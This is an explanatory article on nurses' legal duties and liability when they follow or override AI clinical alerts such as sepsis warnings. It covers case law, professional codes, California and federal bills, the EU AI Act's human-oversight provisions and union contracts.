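A nurse must stay within the scope of their license, even when the software recommends something only a prescriber may order. Within that scope, the law compares the nurse's actions with what a reasonably careful nurse would have done in the same situation. A nurse who carries out a step that a careful nurse would have questioned therefore cannot fully defend it by saying that the computer flagged it or that the physician ordered it.

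The nurse also has to respect an informed refusal. Treating a capable adult who has said no can count as battery, an unlawful touching, even if the treatment is done well and helps. Under California's nursing regulations, a competent nurse acts as the patient's advocate by trying to change decisions that are "against the interests or wishes of the client." This covers both kinds of departure, since a dangerous volume of fluid is against the man's interests and a drip he has refused is against his wishes.

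A refusal is informed only if the patient knows what it may lead to. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), a woman declined a Pap smear and later died of cervical cancer. The California Supreme Court held that a physician who recommends a test must explain the important risks of declining it. The case concerned a physician, but it gives a nurse good reason to bring the prescriber to the bedside rather than just chart "patient refused."

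The best-known case on a nurse's duty to speak up is *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 1965. An 18-year-old college football player had broken his leg, and a physician at the hospital put it in a plaster cast. The player was soon in great pain, and his toes swelled and darkened, then became cold and numb. After two weeks he moved to a hospital in St. Louis, where surgeons eventually had to amputate the leg below the knee.

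The court upheld a verdict against the hospital, partly because the jury could reasonably find that the nurses had not checked the circulation in his leg often enough and that skilled nurses would have recognized the danger. Once the danger was recognizable, the nurses had a duty to tell the physician and, if he did not act, the hospital authorities. The nurses were not defendants, and the decision binds only Illinois courts, though courts and nursing schools elsewhere have long cited it.

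The court in *Darling* also allowed the jury to consider the hospital's bylaws, state regulations and accreditation standards as evidence of the standard of care, but did not treat them as conclusive. By the same reasoning, a family's lawyer could use a sepsis protocol to argue that the nurse should have started fluid, and the nurse's lawyer could reply that a careful nurse would have stopped to ask. When Adam Hart refused to give fluid to a dialysis patient, a physician happened to overhear. Otherwise, under the reasoning in *Darling*, Hart would have had to find one.

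### What the professional codes add

The American Nurses Association's *Code of Ethics for Nurses* (2025) is the American profession's main ethical standard, though it is not a statute. It makes nurses responsible and accountable for their own practice and includes a section on patients' right to self-determination. The passage on limiting a person's rights, as amended by the American Nurses Association's *Code of Ethics for Nurses Corrections* (2025), describes any such limit as "a serious departure from the standard of care." A nurse who overrides a patient's refusal therefore needs a justification other than an alert.

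The American Nurses Association's Code of Ethics covers AI in section 7.5, part of *Provision 7*. Under this section, nurses should recognize that AI is already deeply embedded in care, including in algorithms that support clinical decisions. They need to understand how the data they enter affects later alerts and decisions. They should also weigh the benefits and harms of new technology, maintain the patient's dignity and make sure nurses have a say in health systems' decisions.

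This guidance is mostly about choosing and developing technology. It does not cover what a nurse should do about an alert that seems wrong, so the nurse has to rely on the Code's general duties of advocacy and accountability. In February 2025 the association also softened the sentence about appreciating AI's role, changing "must" to "should". The Code uses "must" for duties and "should" for expectations that need not be moral imperatives.

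In April 2026 the American Nurses Association convened nursing leaders to discuss AI. The association reported that the leaders saw a risk of overreliance on AI, and that accountability and liability were unclear when AI influences care (American Nurses Association, 2026). Yet according to Pennic (2026), their report also calls nurses the final accountable decision-makers. That overstates what a registered nurse controls, since other people set the dose and the alert threshold. It is fairer to hold the nurse accountable for examining the patient, reporting what the patient wants, and calling someone who can change the order.

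In *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, the American Academy of Nursing says that AI should support nurses' clinical judgment, not replace it. The academy wants every AI tool used in a patient's care to explain its outputs clearly, and it wants developers to disclose model updates. It also says that patients, families and clinicians have a right to know when and how AI is in use. These demands are reasonable, but in experiments, explanations have done little to help clinicians catch bad advice, so an explanation on the screen would not make it fair to blame a nurse for every missed error.

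The International Council of Nurses, a federation of national nursing associations, addressed AI in the 2021 revision of its code of ethics. Under the code, nurses are to ensure that care remains centered on the person and that AI and devices such as care robots support, rather than replace, human relationships.

### Liability for following and for overriding

To win a negligence case, a patient or family generally has to show that someone gave care below the required standard and that this caused harm. A nurse can fall below the standard by following a wrong suggestion, for example by seeing a patient's dialysis catheter, saying nothing, and giving two liters of fluid. Overriding a correct suggestion can also fall below it, for example if the nurse closes a sepsis alert without going to the bedside.

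In both cases the nurse's conduct matters more than whether the software was right. A nurse who examined the patient, called the prescriber promptly and recorded the reasons may have acted carefully even if the patient did have sepsis. Hospital software usually logs when an alert appeared and how someone responded, so a lawyer can compare the nurse's account with that record. If the nurse selected "no infection suspected" because the patient had declined treatment, that entry would be a poor defense because it gives the wrong reason.

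A patient's refusal changes what counts as careful treatment. If the man understood the risks and refused more IV fluid, withholding it is correct even if it would have saved him. A nurse who guesses his wishes from his age or a do-not-resuscitate order has much less protection. If he wanted antibiotics and died without them, the nurse's belief that he wanted no more treatment would be a weak defence in court.

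The hospital usually pays for an employed nurse's negligence, because employers are liable for what their staff do in the course of their work. A hospital can also be at fault itself, for instance if it kept using a protocol it knew was unsafe for dialysis patients. But the nurse's license is personal, and the state board can discipline a nurse even if nobody sues.

Liability for developers is less settled. A developer may argue that it sold a tool to support professionals and that the nurse should have caught the mistake. The nurse's failure to override the tool could be a superseding cause, a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility. Federal law gives developers another reason to emphasize the clinician's role. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software is not regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently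 review the basis for its recommendations.

Developers can fairly argue that they don't control everything, since hospitals choose alert thresholds, write protocols and decide how many patients each nurse has. When Epic's first sepsis model performed badly in Michigan, the company blamed the threshold that researchers had chosen. But courts are generally reluctant to treat a foreseeable mistake as a superseding cause, which would relieve the developer of liability, and experiments on automation bias make it foreseeable that nurses will sometimes follow wrong suggestions.

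An existing California law, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026), bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not stop a developer or hospital from arguing that a nurse should have overridden the AI.

### How jurors might see it

The experiments on jurors' reactions concern physicians. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer published one in the *Journal of Nuclear Medicine* in 2021. About 2,000 American adults read about a physician who received AI advice on a drug dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants judged the physician more favorably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. A physician who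 rejected unusual advice and gave standard care got no similar benefit.

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study of radiologists' liability, Michael Bernstein and colleagues had 1,334 participants read about a radiologist being sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| It had also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
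| It had found the abnormality | 73% | 79% |

When participants also learned how often the AI raised false alarms, the share siding with the patient in the brain-bleed case fell from 73% to 49%. The share fell much less in the lung cancer case.

A sepsis alert normally recommends standard care, so these results suggest that jurors would be harder on a clinician who overrides a correct alert than on one who follows it. They also suggest that a nurse's lawyer should tell the jury how many of the hospital's alerts are false. But jurors might expect nurses to follow protocols more closely than physicians do, or forgive them more readily because they have less authority. The participants also decided alone after reading a short description, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Neither experiment included a patient who had refused the treatment.

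### American law in December 2026

No federal law gives clinicians a general right to override AI. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported in May that Congress had not yet passed any significant law on AI in health care. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counted more than 280 state bills in the first half of the year, of which 29 had become law in 20 states. Many of these concern chatbots, insurers or disclosure to patients, and few directly address a nurse who disagrees with an alert.

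| Measure | Status | What it means for a nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Right to Override Act (US Senate) | Introduced October 9, 2025; still in committee in August 2026 | Would protect overrides and ban reprisals |
| California AB 1979 | Signed September 30, 2026 | Hospitals must take reasonable steps to preserve professional judgment |
| California AB 2575 | Vetoed September 30, 2026 | Would have banned retaliation for overriding or relying on a tool |
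| Washington HB 2155 | In force since June 11, 2026 | AI may not present itself as a nurse |
| Illinois HB 4804 | Bill | Would give nurses access to the data behind a recommendation |

The Stand (2026) reports that the Washington State Nurses Association made HB 2155 one of its priorities. The bill protects patients from mistaking software for a nurse, but it does not help nurses who disagree with an AI recommendation. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4804* is more relevant to such disagreements because it would let nurses see the inputs and main factors behind any recommendation used in direct patient care. It would also prohibit triage, discharge and staffing decisions based solely on AI.

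California's AB 1979 is the most important new state law for nurses. As an ordinary statute passed in 2026, it takes effect on January 1, 2027, so hospitals are still preparing for it. The law requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed staff can exercise independent judgment within their scope of practice whenever a decision-support system's output informs care. It also bars AI from independently performing a clinical function that legally requires a license.

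The law leaves "reasonable steps" open to interpretation. A hospital could argue that a sentence in its policy manual is enough, while a nurse could argue that it also needs a quick way to reach a prescriber at night. The law also may not cover every tool. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes the July version, which covered scores derived from machine learning, statistics or data analysis but excluded a "calculator," so an insulin program that only does arithmetic might fall outside it. The regulators of facilities and professions enforce the law and can investigate a hospital, but an investigation is of limited use to a nurse who has just lost a shift or a job.

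### The fight over AB 2575

A later version of California's AB 2575 would have barred employers from retaliating against workers, including nurses, solely for overriding or relying on a decision-support tool, according to the Legislature's analysis. Workers could have complained to the state Labor Commissioner. The bill would also have barred developers and hospitals from using a worker's failure to override the tool as a defense against liability.

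Liz Ortega, the bill's author, told Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575* that workers were in "a double bind" because they risk blame for following a wrong output and retaliation for overriding it. Carmen Comsti of the California Nurses Association said nurses' jobs already include alerting physicians to something that may harm a patient. It was sensible to protect workers who follow the software as well as those who override it, because a nurse who fears punishment only for following it has an incentive to refuse good advice.

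The California Hospital Association opposed the bill. Its spokesman, David Simon, said the association interpreted the bill as shielding clinicians from consequences if they override a tool and harm a patient. Ortega replied that nurses would still have to follow the standard of care. The hospitals' concern deserves weight, because many overrides are mistakes and an employer must be able to retrain a nurse who keeps dismissing correct alerts. The word "solely" partly addressed this concern, since an employer could still act on poor care.

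The California Medical Association also opposed the bill. The state's public health department expected the bill to cost it $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year, and the Labor Commissioner's office expected $3 million to $7 million. Sarah Rahman, a physician who oversees information systems at a public hospital in Oakland, supported the intent but worried that the bill would require the same paperwork for low-risk and high-risk tools. Simon argued that it could slow down cost-saving AI when hospitals were facing federal cuts. Ortega accepted an amendment, requested by developers, letting courts consider the reasonable precautions developers had taken.

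Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 and vetoed AB 2575 on the same day. According to Azra Bihorac's commentary *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), Newsom objected that AB 2575 would require the Labor Commissioner to decide clinical questions beyond the office's expertise. He did not discuss the bill's liability provisions in his veto message. Bihorac points out that the law now preserves clinicians' judgment but lacks the proposed protections for those who disagree with an algorithm.

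The California Hospital Association was neutral on the amended AB 1979, according to its *Bill Tracker*. Employers could more easily accept a general duty to preserve judgment than a specific ban on punishing people for using it. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that the unions were still pleased overall, since seven of the nine AI bills they had backed became law.

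### The federal proposal

The *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill that Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Congress, is broader than either California bill. It covers tools based on clinical guidelines as well as learned models, so it would probably include fixed-rule sepsis alerts. Employers would have to let a health professional override an output promptly if the professional judged the override appropriate for the patient. That wording seems broad enough to include overrides based on a patient's goals of care.

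Employers would also have to train staff in how and when to override a tool, and set up a committee on AI with at least as many non-managers as managers. Employers could not dismiss workers, give them worse schedules or give them poor performance reviews for a permitted override. Fines could reach $76,987 per violation, and ten times that for repeat violations.

The bill would restrict the sharing of data on how often a particular nurse overrides the software, but not in malpractice cases, so a record of overrides could still be used in court. This exception is defensible because an injured patient needs evidence, but it means the bill would protect nurses less from lawsuits than from losing their jobs.

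LegiScan's *US SB2997* (2025) lists no action on the bill after its referral to committee on the day of its introduction.

### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on both the developers of high-risk AI systems and the organizations that use them. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organizations using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

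The word "authority" is the most useful one for nurses. A hospital could hardly meet this duty if it named the bedside nurse as overseer but forbade the nurse to pause a step without a physician's approval. The Act does not make every nurse who receives an alert an overseer, and it does not change national rules on who may prescribe. Alerts that follow only fixed rules written by people generally fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

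The Act would usually class a learned sepsis model as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The high-risk duties for such devices were originally due to start on August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2, 2028. European nurses therefore cannot yet rely on these duties for AI in medical devices. Separate EU rules on defective products, including software, will make it easier for injured patients to claim against a developer without proving negligence. These rules apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

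### Does a right on paper protect the nurse?

Legal protection may come too late to prevent retaliation, as a case from Texas shows. In 2009 two nurses at a small public hospital in Winkler County, Anne Mitchell and Vickilyn Galle, reported a physician to the state medical board over patient safety. Texas law already prohibited retaliation for such reports, but the hospital fired them, and prosecutors charged them with misusing official information, which carried a possible prison sentence. The prosecutors dropped the case against Galle, a jury quickly acquitted Mitchell, and the two later shared a $750,000 settlement. The case did not involve AI, and retaliation is seldom so extreme.

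A right to override would have similar limits. If a manager gave Melissa Beebe a poor review after she declined to draw blood for a sepsis alert, she would have to show that the override was the reason, while the manager could point to slow charting or a late call to the physician. The word "solely" in AB 2575 would have made her case harder to prove. She would also need to know that the right existed, which can't be assumed at a hospital where she and management gave different accounts of the existing rules.

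The right also would not give a registered nurse any new clinical powers. Both the federal bill and AB 2575 protect only decisions within the nurse's scope of practice. A nurse who wanted to give a smaller volume of fluid would still need to reach a prescriber and get an order.

Texas also has a "safe harbor" law that comes closer to what a nurse needs during a shift. A nurse who is told to do something they believe would violate their duty to a patient can ask for a review by a committee of nursing peers. The nurse must ask at the time, and the employer may not punish a request made in good faith. This would answer part of Newsom's objection to AB 2575, because nurses rather than a labor official would judge the clinical question. However, the committee meets later, so someone still has to decide about the patient's fluid now.

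### Union contracts

Unions can negotiate protections without waiting for a legislature. AI was an issue when nurses at three large New York hospital systems went on strike in January 2026. Mills Rodrigo describes picketers outside NewYork-Presbyterian with signs such as "Ask for a real nurse." The strike ended in February with contracts that included safeguards on AI, according to the New York State Nurses Association.

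The wording of such a safeguard determines how much it helps at the bedside. A promise not to replace nurses with software protects jobs but offers no guidance to a nurse who disagrees with a sepsis alert. A clause protecting professional judgment would be more relevant, particularly if it also covered the time a nurse spends reaching a prescriber.

Many union contracts also allow discipline only for "just cause" and let the union take a dispute to an independent arbitrator. A nurse punished for an override could then require the employer to justify the penalty, instead of having to prove retaliation. Like the Labor Commissioner, the arbitrator may know little about sepsis, but can hear from clinicians on both sides. Most American nurses do not belong to a union, so the hospital's policy may be their only written protection of this kind.
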